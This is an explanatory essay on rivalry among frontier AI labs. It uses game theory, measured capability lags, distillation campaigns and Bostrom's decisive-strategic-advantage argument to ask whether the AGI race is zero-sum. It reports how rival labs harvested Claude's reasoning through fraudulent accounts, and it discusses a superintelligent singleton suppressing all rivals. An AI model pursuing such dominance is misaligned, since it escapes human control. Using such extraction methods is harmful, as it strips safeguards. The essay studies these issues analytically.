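# Competition between frontier AI labs and whether the race to AGI is zero-sum

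## What is the race to AGI, and what would make it zero-sum?

The race to AGI is the common name for the competition among a handful of companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans. The companies define AGI differently, so they don't agree on what would count as reaching it. Frontier labs are the companies that train models at or near the highest capability reached so far.

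Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division, thinks "race" is the wrong word. A host of the Moonshots Podcast (December 2025) asked him whether Microsoft's chief executive wanted him to "win AGI" or to make the company self-sufficient. Suleyman answered that he did not think there was "really a winning of AGI". He said a race implies a finish line and a zero-sum contest, in which whatever one party gains the others lose, with "medals for one, two and three, but not five, six and seven".

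His reason is diffusion, the spread of a capability from the lab that first had it to everyone else. Science and technology spread everywhere at once, he said, "or within a year or two". If that is right, the fifth lab to arrive still has a working system. He said Microsoft's goal is therefore to be able to train its own frontier models from scratch, which he expected to take many years.

Suleyman's earlier startup, Inflection AI, raised $1.5 billion and built what he called the largest cluster of Nvidia H100 chips at the time. Then Meta released Llama, an open-weight model that anyone could download and run. Suleyman said this undermined Inflection's capital base. He said companies that built on Llama or rented access to other firms' models, such as the search startup Perplexity, had far lower costs. This example of diffusion supports his claim that latecomers can enter the field, but Inflection,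 which had spent heavily to be early, lost out.

He acknowledged in the same answer that the labs compete hard, saying "We're all going as fast as we possibly can." He said chief executives call each other's researchers every day, and described the industry as being in "hyper competitive mode". He used the banned word himself when he said that many labs are "racing" to close the loop in which AI models generate and judge the training data for their successors.

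A month earlier, Suleyman had made the same denial in writing. "We reject narratives about a race to AGI," he wrote in Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, the post that announced a new team to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans across nearly all fields. Goldman and Kahn (2025) still used the word "race" in their headline, *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*. Microsoft was starting late, partly because its earlier contract with OpenAI had kept it from pursuing AGI, according to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025). A company that starts late has an obvious interest in denying that there is a race. That doesn't make Suleyman wrong, but it is a reason to check his argument against other evidence. The technology writer M.G. Siegler (2026) dismisses such denials in *Pushing or Pacing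 or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, writing that the labs "don't like to frame it that way publicly, but come on."

Demis Hassabis, another founder of DeepMind and now its chief executive under Google, argued in Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep the technology safe. He and Suleyman could both be right, since what the labs do during the race is a separate question from Suleyman's, which is who collects the rewards at the end.

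### Who is competing, and for what

Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini) have dominated frontier AI. In *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, Pejic (2026) places Meta and SpaceX, which owns the Grok models, well behind these three and says Microsoft and Amazon work heavily with other firms' models. Several Chinese institutions are also pursuing AGI, as is Safe Superintelligence, the startup of former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever.

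Observers disagree about which labs are ahead. On November 26, 2026, Parekh's *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* described a two-way race between Anthropic and OpenAI, and reported that their best public models were tied on a capability index kept by the research group Epoch AI. Pejic, writing on December 4, thinks the contest has narrowed to Anthropic and Google. Pejic gives more weight to money and distribution, where Google is strong because it designs its own chips, runs its own cloud and owns the search engine and phone software through which people reach its models.

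The labs compete for customers, capital, chips and staff, and success with one helps with the rest. By Pejic's figures, Anthropic took in $17 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 against OpenAI's $10 billion, and much of its strength is in sales to businesses. Revenue attracts investors. Anthropic's stock market debut in November and a private placement together raised $107 billion. That money buys compute, meaning the chips, data centers and electricity needed to train and run models. Pejic argues that at the frontier cash often translates directly into better models, which bring in more customers. The labs therefore hurried to go public first. When Anthropic filed its papers in June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) described an immediate advantage in securing chips, data centers and talent for whichever of the two labs listed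 first. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted that Google was planning to raise $80 billion for its own AI buildout at the time, so the advantage may not last.

The labs also compete to reach AGI first. The prize is everything a lab gains by getting there before its rivals, from revenue to power, and its value is much harder to estimate. It might be worth a few quarters of strong earnings, or far more if the first lab could use AGI to speed up its own research, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Suleyman called that "probably the threshold moment if it works".

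### Three small games

In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, a game is zero-sum if the players' total gains equal their total losses however they play. Poker among friends is the standard example, since every dollar one player wins is a dollar another player loses.

Suppose two labs must each choose between Careful and Fast without knowing the other's choice. A lab that chooses Careful finishes its safety work before moving on, while a lab that chooses Fast cuts that work short to reach AGI sooner. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the logic. They represent whatever a lab values, and higher numbers are better for that lab.

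| Choices | Fixed prize | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Careful | 5 each (total 10) | 3 each (total 6) | 4 each (total 8) |
| One Fast, one Careful | Fast gets 7, Careful gets 3 (total 10) | Fast gets 4, Careful gets 1 (total 5) | Fast gets 3, Careful gets 1 (total 4) |
| Both Fast | 5 each (total 10) | 2 each (total 4) | 2 each (total 4) |

With the fixed prize, the two labs' payoffs add up to 10 in every row. Subtracting 5 from each payoff would make the total zero without changing either lab's best choice. Fast is the better choice whatever the rival does, because it earns 7 instead of 5 against a careful rival and 5 instead of 3 against a fast one. So both labs choose Fast and split the prize evenly, as they would have if both had chosen Careful.

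In a truly zero-sum race between two labs, no outcome is better for both than any other, so together they lose nothing by racing and gain nothing by agreeing to stop. The public might be worse off when both labs rush, but a zero-sum model of the race counts only the labs' gains and losses.

The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story about two suspects whom a prosecutor questions separately. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both keep quiet than if both confess. In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, persuaded two colleagues to play a game of this form a hundred times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) defines the game by the order of four payoffs. From best to worst, they are the payoffs for defecting alone, joint cooperation, joint defection and cooperating alone.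 In the labs' version these are 4, 3, 2 and 1.

The total payoff now varies from 4 to 6, so the game is not zero-sum, but each lab still does better by going Fast. Against a careful rival, a lab gets 4 by going Fast and 3 by going Careful. Against a fast rival, it gets 2 by going Fast and 1 by going Careful. Both labs therefore go Fast and get 2 each, though they would get 3 each if both were Careful. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither lab can gain by changing its choice alone.

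Even if the race has no fixed prize and isn't zero-sum, it can still push both labs toward risk, and the labs themselves have most to regret when it does.

The stag hunt comes from Rousseau, who imagined hunters who can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts, though any one of them could catch a passing hare alone. In the labs' version, a lab gets 4 from Careful and 3 from Fast if its rival chooses Careful, but 1 from Careful and 2 from Fast if its rival chooses Fast. Each lab does best by matching its rival, so both-Careful and both-Fast are stable. Both labs prefer the careful outcome, but a lab that chooses Careful when its rival chooses Fast gets the worst payoff in the game. Skyrms (2001) writes in *The Stag Hunt* that rational players can reach the better outcome, but "they need a measure of trust to do so".

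Let *p* be the probability a lab gives to its rival being Careful. Choosing Careful then earns 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, on average, and choosing Fast earns 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Careful is better when *p* is above one half. If a joint rush is more dangerous than the labs had thought, so that both-Fast is worth only 1.5 each, the threshold falls to one third. The worse a joint rush would be, the less trust a lab needs before Careful is its better choice. Katzke and Futerman (2025) rely on this point in *The Manhattan Trap*, where they argue that a race between states to superintelligence is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They reason that checks on a rival's compliance could then be far from perfect and still be good enough.

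The two games differ in whether a lab would still go Fast if it were certain that its rival would be Careful. It would in the prisoner's dilemma, because the reward for racing alone (4) is higher than the reward for joint care (3), but it would not in the stag hunt. Labs described as being in a "race" could be playing either game, and which one they are playing may change as opinions about the danger change. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find that as two rival states come to see losing control as more harmful, they move from forced racing to a game of trust or a mutual pause. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find a similar pattern for two firms that both profit when both advance. The firms still race when the risk of disaster is low, but at middling risk either racing or restraint can be stable.

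Repetition also matters, because labs choose again with every model and each can punish the other next time. Skyrms works through an example with the payoffs from the prisoner's dilemma above. Suppose there is always a 60 percent chance of another round, and a lab may either go Fast every time or stay Careful until its rival goes Fast, and then go Fast for good. Two labs that follow the conditional policy get 7.5 each in total. A lab that always goes Fast against a conditional rival gets 7, so it would do better to follow the conditional policy too. But two labs that always go Fast get 5 each, and a lab that tries the conditional policy against such a rival gets only 4. The dilemma has become a stag hunt. With these payoffs, the chance of another round must be above one half for this to happen. Below that, always going Fast is again the better choice against either kind of rival.

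Suleyman's claim that the race has no finish line matters here because restraint can benefit a lab when there is always another model and another chance for rivals to retaliate. But if one lab expects to reach a system that settles the contest for good, the round before that system is the last one, and the threat of later punishment no longer deters it.

### Three questions inside one phrase

People who say that the race is or isn't zero-sum are usually answering one of three questions, and the answers can come apart.

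Whether the race is zero-sum depends partly on whether the prize is fixed. Labs compete for some things that are fixed, such as market share. Anthropic takes 55 percent of what businesses spend on calling AI models from their own software, according to figures Pejic cites from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, which leaves 45 percent for its competitors. Similarly, a researcher can hold only one full-time job, and only one lab can be first. But the total revenue available to the labs is growing. Pejic puts revenue growth at both Anthropic and OpenAI at roughly 50 percent a quarter, which could not happen if each were simply taking the other's customers.

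Another is whether the danger is shared. If a catastrophe could hurt every lab, whichever one caused it, the race can't be strictly zero-sum, because everyone can lose together. Suleyman told the podcast that very powerful systems threaten the person misusing them as much as the victim, and he expects that within 20 years every major power will find cooperation on safety "completely rational for self-preservation". But a shared danger doesn't guarantee caution. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a lab that breaks from joint care gains 1 while its rival loses 2, since it keeps the whole gain and bears only part of the damage.

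The remaining question is whether late arrivals still profit, which is what Suleyman's talk of medals is about. This is separate from the size of the prize, since the slower lab in the fixed-prize game still gets 3, and a growing prize could in principle all go to one winner. Diffusion can change the labs' choices in two ways. First, it can shrink the reward for racing alone, since rivals soon have the same technology. If that reward in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 4 to 2.5, below the 3 each lab gets when both are careful, the game would become a stag hunt, and trust could keep both labs careful. If it fell only to 3.5, both labs would go on racing. Second, diffusion can raise what the careful lab gets when its rival rushes. If that rose from 1 to above 2, a lab with a rushing rival would do better to stay careful than to rush too.

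A version of Suleyman's argument applies to safety as well as profit. It depends on how fast capabilities spread and what a lab can do with its lead before they do. But capabilities that reach the fifth lab may also reach people who want to do harm, a problem Hassabis raised about open models. Researchers can at least measure whether Suleyman's "year or two" is correct.

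## How quickly do capabilities spread from one lab to the others?

Suleyman's estimate of a "year or two" is too long. Most estimates from 2025 and 2026 put the best open-weight models and the best Chinese models three to ten months behind the best American ones, and the leading American labs are even closer to each other. But a short lag supports his conclusion only if a lab that arrives late can still make money.

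### How a capability travels

Published research is the oldest way capabilities spread between labs. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and every frontier lab has built on it since. Rivals can take the idea from a paper, but they still have to work out the engineering and pay for the training. Labs have become more guarded. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it did not disclose the model's size or training compute.

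Researchers also carry knowledge between labs when they change employers. They can't take code or data with them, but they know which experiments failed, and that can save the new employer months. Hardly anyone has measured this effect. According to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hiring can also spread safety practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practice won them over. He says those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice after a few recruits have done so.

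Sometimes a capability spreads just because other labs learn that it is possible. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in a long chain of text before they answer. OpenAI kept the training method secret and hid the raw reasoning from users, but every other lab now knew that the approach worked and was worth the compute, so none of them had to take the risk of finding out for themselves.

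Training costs also fall, because chips get better and researchers find more efficient methods. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. Less than two years later, the Chinese lab DeepSeek trained its R1 model with about a fifth as many, and R1 scored more than 13 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. In January 2026, Kimi K2.5, from another Chinese lab, Moonshot AI, came within two points of GPT-5's score of 150. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Kimi K2.5 took less than a tenth of the compute, though the figure for GPT-5 is very rough. These comparisons overstate the efficiency of a latecomer that trained on a rival's outputs, because they leave out the compute the rival used.

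Open-weight releases spread capabilities the most, because they give other developers a finished model to study or train further. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

### Distillation, and the attempts to stop it

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the same abilities. A developer sends a strong "teacher" model many tasks, keeps the good answers and trains a weaker "student" model to produce answers like them. Labs routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. A rival with access to the teacher can do it too.

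Distillation can be done with small amounts of data. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 training examples in two languages to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. They also warned that developers who rely too heavily on distillation end up waiting for other people's breakthroughs. A student model learns from answers its teacher can already give, so distillation can help a lab narrow a gap but is a poor way to overtake other labs.

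Other campaigns were far larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese lab, MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the labs went through resellers that spread the traffic over many accounts and replaced each one that Anthropic banned. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which is the text needed to train a reasoning model. Others had Claude grade answers, so that the grades could serve as the reward in later training. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

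By September, Anthropic had identified seven China-based labs that it said had run distillation attacks on Claude. One campaign by Alibaba involved 151 million exchanges, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason China is catching up. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also mattered. Both sides have a stake in the question. Anthropic supports export controls on chips, and if Chinese labs progressed by copying model outputs, their progress isn't evidence that the controls have failed.

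The defenses that American labs built in 2026 offer a rough test of whether capabilities spread to Chinese labs mainly through distillation. If they did, those labs should fall further behind once they can no longer harvest the data. Anthropic's early measures included software that detects suspicious traffic patterns, stricter checks on the education, research and startup accounts that distillers had exploited, and sharing technical clues with other labs. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that newer methods had cut the data harvested by about 90 to 99 percent. The newer methods restrict access to Claude's reasoning, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026).

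A first sign of an effect appeared a month later. The Chinese lab Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but did not. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) quotes an unnamed person who blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. Z.AI instead released GLM-5.4, which it built on an older and smaller model. The American account predicts such delays, but the evidence here is one delay and one anonymous source, and new limits on chips may push the launch back further.

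Distillers blocked by one lab can also switch to another lab's models. In December, The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reported that many Chinese developers had turned to Google's models after Anthropic and OpenAI cracked down. A lab that acts alone to block distillation protects its own work, but does much less to slow the spread of capabilities while developers can still distill a comparable model. To slow that spread, labs need to cooperate, which is unusual among companies that compete this hard.

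### DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 is the best-known case of rapid catching up. DeepSeek released it on January 20, 2025, four months after OpenAI had shown that reasoning models worked. DeepSeek also published the weights and a description of the method, so what it had learned spread in turn.

R1 scored 139 on Epoch AI's index, ahead of the smaller o1-mini (137), released four months earlier in September 2024, and behind the full o1 (143), released five weeks earlier in December. The scores come from two editions of the index, so the comparison is approximate. In a January 2025 analysis, Epoch described R1 as rivaling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

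The lag then grew again. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and by December no Chinese model had passed it on Epoch's index. R1 also had less commercial effect than its fame suggests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work". They say the mid-2026 models are different because Z.AI's GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that customers pay Anthropic for. If so, Chinese labs caught up on commercially useful work about a year and a half later than on tests.

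### How long is the lag?

There is no standard way to measure a lag, and the choice of method can double the answer.

Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the best models overall by an average of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The lag was the time since that date. To test significance, Epoch recalculated the scores many times from resampled benchmark results, and it counted the open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in as few as 5 percent of those runs. When Epoch required a higher score outright, the average lag rose to six months.

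The gap in points suggests an even longer lag. The open models were 8 points behind on average, and the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, so the gap equals about seven months of progress. Epoch compares it to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

For Chinese models, Epoch AI used a simpler rule, counting two models as equal if they were within one point. It found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025. The lag ranged from four to 14 months, with the longest being the time a Chinese lab took to pass GPT-4. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, yet Epoch AI had estimated that open-weight models lagged by only three months over almost the same period. Part of the difference is probably due to how ties were treated. American open-weight models such as Meta's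 Llama also shortened the open-weight lag but not the Chinese one.

The size of the lag also depends on the day it is measured. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures how long before each open model's release a closed model first scored as high. Z.AI's GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind by this measure in June 2026. The lag is shortest on release day and grows until the next release, so this figure will usually be lower than a daily average.

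All these estimates rest largely on public benchmarks, which developers can study and train for. *How far behind are open models?* compares nine public benchmarks with eight private ones. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks, including two that developers could not have seen, and estimated that the model was about eight months behind.

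The gap between labs can vary widely from test to test, as it did for Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) after K3 beat every American model in a ranking of front-end coding, where people vote for the result they prefer. But K3 got only about 39 percent on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, far behind the best Western models, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found it well below the newest frontier models at hacking. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that it was six months behind overall, and no less than four.

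Hacking ability is worth measuring separately because it is dangerous. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each, and on a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matched each open model with the closed model that performed most like it and counted the months between their releases. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on the short tasks and almost seven on the network attack. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. AISI cautions that the closed models GLM-5.2 matched came out before April 2026, when two closed models made some of the largest jumps it had recorded. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. In October, Epoch put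 the best open-weight model, by then GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind.

The lag among the American labs is much shorter. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each released a model within the same two weeks in February 2026, and Epoch scored all three between 155.3 and 156.6. That spread equals about five weeks of frontier progress, and the uncertainty in each score is several times larger than the spread. Meta's Muse Spark reached about the same level in April.

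| Measured by | What trails what | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight behind best, 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight behind best, January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Epoch AI | Chinese behind American, 2023 to December 2025 | 7 (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 behind American, 2026 | About 8 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight behind closed, private tests only | 8 to 10 |
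| AISI | Open-weight behind closed at hacking, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight behind closed at hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 |

In November 2026, while explaining why a six-week delay to Anthropic's next model was a real sacrifice, Amodei wrote that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (reposted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The first claim fits Epoch's scores, and the measured averages of seven and eight months are within the upper limit given in the second. Both claims also suit his argument, since a narrow lead over OpenAI makes the delay look like a sacrifice and a wider lead over China makes it look safe. But he has information about Anthropic's unreleased work that outside testers lack.

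Public estimates of the lag may be too low, because Epoch AI notes that closed labs sometimes hold back their most capable models, and a model without public scores can't enter the index. Epoch also found that progress at the frontier almost doubled in speed in April 2024, so a lab that has stayed six months behind throughout is now further behind in ability.

### What stays with the lab that has it

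Ideas spread between labs more easily than compute does. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about seven times as much compute to train GPT-5 in 2025 as DeepSeek used to train V4-Pro in 2026. Distillation reduces the need for compute but does not eliminate it. According to The Business Times, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to data centers abroad.

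A lab also keeps the revenue it earned before its rivals caught up. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's revenue at more than $65 billion a year in August 2026, and a rival that matches Claude's abilities six months later receives none of what customers have already paid.

A lab that gains customers also gains data on what people ask for, where the model fails and how they correct it. Rivals' efforts to get such data suggest that it is valuable. ClawBeat reports that the distillers bought transcripts of users' conversations from resellers, and fed conversations between their own models and users into Claude.

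A lab that keeps its best model for its own use closes several of the channels through which capabilities spread. Outsiders can't query the model to distill it, and they can't learn from a public release that a new method works. Staff may still carry the knowledge out.

A leading lab has some control over how quickly its capabilities spread. Suleyman described diffusion as something that simply happens to technology, which is mostly true of published science, but in 2026 the leading labs were spending money to slow it down. Anthropic cites safety, since distilled models tend to lack the original's safeguards, but it also objects that distillation lets rivals close a competitive gap. A lab would have less reason to resist distillation if it believed it lost nothing when others caught up.

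### Can a late lab still profit?

Customers certainly benefit from the lower prices. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with 28 cents for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Axios reported that Kimi K3 finished ahead of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in one general ranking, at a price 40 percent lower. These are strong reasons for an American company to try a Chinese model. Open weights are another, because the company can adapt the model and run it on its own machines.

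It is less clear that the late lab makes money. Customers who download the weights need not pay the developer anything, and a lab that wins business by charging a fraction of the leader's price may not recover the cost of training. Inflection's experience with Llama illustrates this risk. Fast diffusion moves value from the labs to their customers, so the race can be very good for the world and still leave the labs competing for less profit. The evidence supports Suleyman if "not zero-sum" means that society as a whole gains, but there is little evidence so far that the fifth lab to arrive has a good business.

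Dangerous abilities spread along with the useful ones. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not block requests to develop exploits or carry out attacks. Once a model's weights are public, nobody can recall them. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to fix weaknesses using the best closed models, before anyone can download similarly capable models without restrictions.

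Whether a short lag makes the labs more careful depends on what a lead is worth and for how long. In the prisoner's dilemma above, each lab earns 3 if both are careful, and a lab that rushes alone earns 4. Suppose that rushing alone brings in an extra *v* for each month that the lab stays ahead, that rivals take *L* months to catch up, and that the lab keeps a further *K* for good, such as loyal customers or data centers it has paid for. Let *c* be the lab's own share of the added danger. Rushing alone then earns

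3 + *vL* + *K* − *c*.

With invented values of *v* = 0.25, *L* = 6, *K* = 0.5 and *c* = 1, rushing alone earns 4. If the lag shrinks to one month, it earns 2.75, which is less than the 3 from joint care, so the game becomes a stag hunt. But if *K* is 1 or more, rushing alone earns more than 3 however short the lag is.

Suleyman's argument is about *L*, which is roughly half a year between countries and a month or two among the top American labs, according to the measurements. Half a year is long enough for a lab's revenue to more than double at the 50 percent quarterly growth that Pejic reports, though only part of that growth comes from being ahead. Labs spend much of the money on compute, which belongs in *K* because they still have it after rivals match their models.

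Short lags can also make labs less willing to slow down. A six-week delay would erase about half of a three-month lead over the nearest rival, but only a small part of a two-year lead.

I think the disagreement is about how much lasting advantage a lab gets from a lead. If it gets little more than some loyal customers, the measured lags support Suleyman's view. A six-month lead would matter far more if the lab could use it for recursive self-improvement, because the lead might then start to grow.

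## Could one lab gain a lead that the others never close?

No lab has such a lead today, and the top American labs keep overtaking one another. But Suleyman's claim that everyone catches up within a year or two assumes that the leader won't pull too far ahead to be caught in the meantime, and there is an old argument that it could.

### How a short lead could become permanent

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that one project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let it dominate all rivals for good. He thought that whether the first project gains this advantage depends mostly on its lead over the next project and on the length of the takeoff, the time AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

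If the takeoff lasts a few weeks and the next project is three months behind, the first project finishes its takeoff before the second one starts. If it lasts decades, several projects go through it at the same time and none gets far ahead. Bostrom thought either outcome was possible if the takeoff took months or a few years. In earlier races he looked at, including those for the atomic bomb and the satellite, the runner-up arrived a few months to a few years after the winner. So an ordinary lead would suffice if the takeoff was fast enough.

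The leader would still have to use its advantage to stop others from catching up. The United States had the world's only atomic bombs for four years and did not use them to stop other countries from building their own. Bostrom thought a superintelligent system would have fewer reasons to hold back, partly because it would be surer of success. The result could be what he calls a singleton, a world with a single decision-maker at the top that can prevent any threat to its supremacy.

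*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) explains why people who hold this view expect leads to grow. Once AI systems do most AI research, the speed of progress depends on how good those systems are at it, so the lab with the best AI improves fastest. AI might even ease shortages of chips and energy by designing better chips. Anthropic similarly predicted in an investor pitch deck, quoted in the paper, that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". At least three companies now have such models.

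### The economics of staying ahead

A lab could also pull ahead without any takeoff, through economies of scale. *Concentrating intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2025) argues that the high fixed cost of training and the need for compute, private data and specialized staff could make the market a natural monopoly, which a single firm can serve more cheaply than several.

As a made-up example, suppose training a model costs $10 billion and serving each customer costs $100 a year. A lab with 100 million customers then spends $200 per customer in the first year, and a lab with 20 million spends $600. The larger lab can charge $300 and make a profit, while the smaller one loses money at any price customers would accept.

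The larger lab also collects more feedback from its users. Korinek and Vipra worry that such advantages could tip the market, meaning that one firm's lead attracts so much business that rivals can't recover. They also worry about companies that own several stages of production, as Google does with chips, data centers and models.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models the loop that Pejic described, in which revenue pays for compute and compute leads to better AI models. The paper calls it self-evident that this loop is already operating within AI firms.

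There is also evidence against tipping. The wiki entry *Korinek & Vipra — Concentrating Intelligence* notes from the same research that labs were competing hard on price and that a newcomer had reached the top in 17 months. But price competition could also force a lab out of the market. Once two labs have paid for training, each can gain customers by undercutting the other until the price nears the $100 cost of service. Neither lab then recovers the $10 billion it spent on training, and the one with less money may have to quit.

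OpenAI's history is better evidence. ChatGPT gave it an early lead in users, revenue and feedback, which on this theory should have kept it in front. Yet Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that OpenAI's revenue was growing threefold to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. According to Pejic's figures, Anthropic was well ahead by the third quarter of 2026. Economies of scale seem to limit how many labs can afford to compete at the frontier, but so far they haven't determined which of those labs leads.

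### What a three-month lead is worth

Suppose one lab stays exactly three months ahead of another, and both labs' AI doubles in capability every *d* months. The leader's AI is then always 2^(3/*d*) times as capable as the other lab's.

| Doubling time | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|
| 6 months | About 1.4 times |
| 3.6 months | About 1.8 times |
| 1 month | 8 times |

The 3.6-month figure comes from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November update from the evaluation group METR. They tracked AI's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. The six-month and one-month figures are for comparison.

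Doubling task length is only a stand-in for doubling capability. A model that can do two-hour tasks isn't obviously twice as capable as one that can do one-hour tasks, and most of METR's tasks involve software. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about an earlier estimate of about 3.5 months, notes that labs concentrate on coding, so other abilities may be growing more slowly. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) raises the possibility that capability rises only by equal steps even if effective compute grows exponentially. If each doubling adds one such step, a three-month lead is worth half a step at the slowest rate in the table and three steps at the fastest, so the advantage still grows, but much less dramatically.

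A lab's lead in months need not grow, even if progress keeps getting faster. Suppose one lab is three months ahead of another, and each lab's speed depends only on how good its own AI is, in the same way for both. The follower then reaches every stage three months after the leader, even though the gap in capability grows as progress speeds up. To get further ahead in months, the leader needs something that its rival won't have at the same stage, such as more compute, or a way to hold the rival back.

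A fixed lead could still be decisive. Suppose the first doubling takes a month and each later one takes half as long as the previous one. Then all the doublings, however many there are, fit within two months (1 + ½ + ¼ + …). A rival three months behind hasn't begun when the leader finishes. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this extreme, in which capability becomes infinite in a finite time. Physical limits would stop any real system well before that, but Bostrom's argument requires only a few very fast doublings.

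Faster progress also changes the incentive to rush. In the formula from the previous section, *v* is what a lab earns for each month it stays ahead by rushing alone, and an eightfold advantage should earn more than a 1.4-fold one. With a lag of one month, a lasting gain of 0.5 and a share of the danger worth 1, rushing alone earns 2.5 + *v*. This is more than the 3 a lab earns from joint care if *v* is above 0.5, so a short lag makes labs careful only if a month in the lead isn't worth too much.

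### Is AI already speeding up the labs?

METR has the best outside evidence, because its staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on models, compute and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

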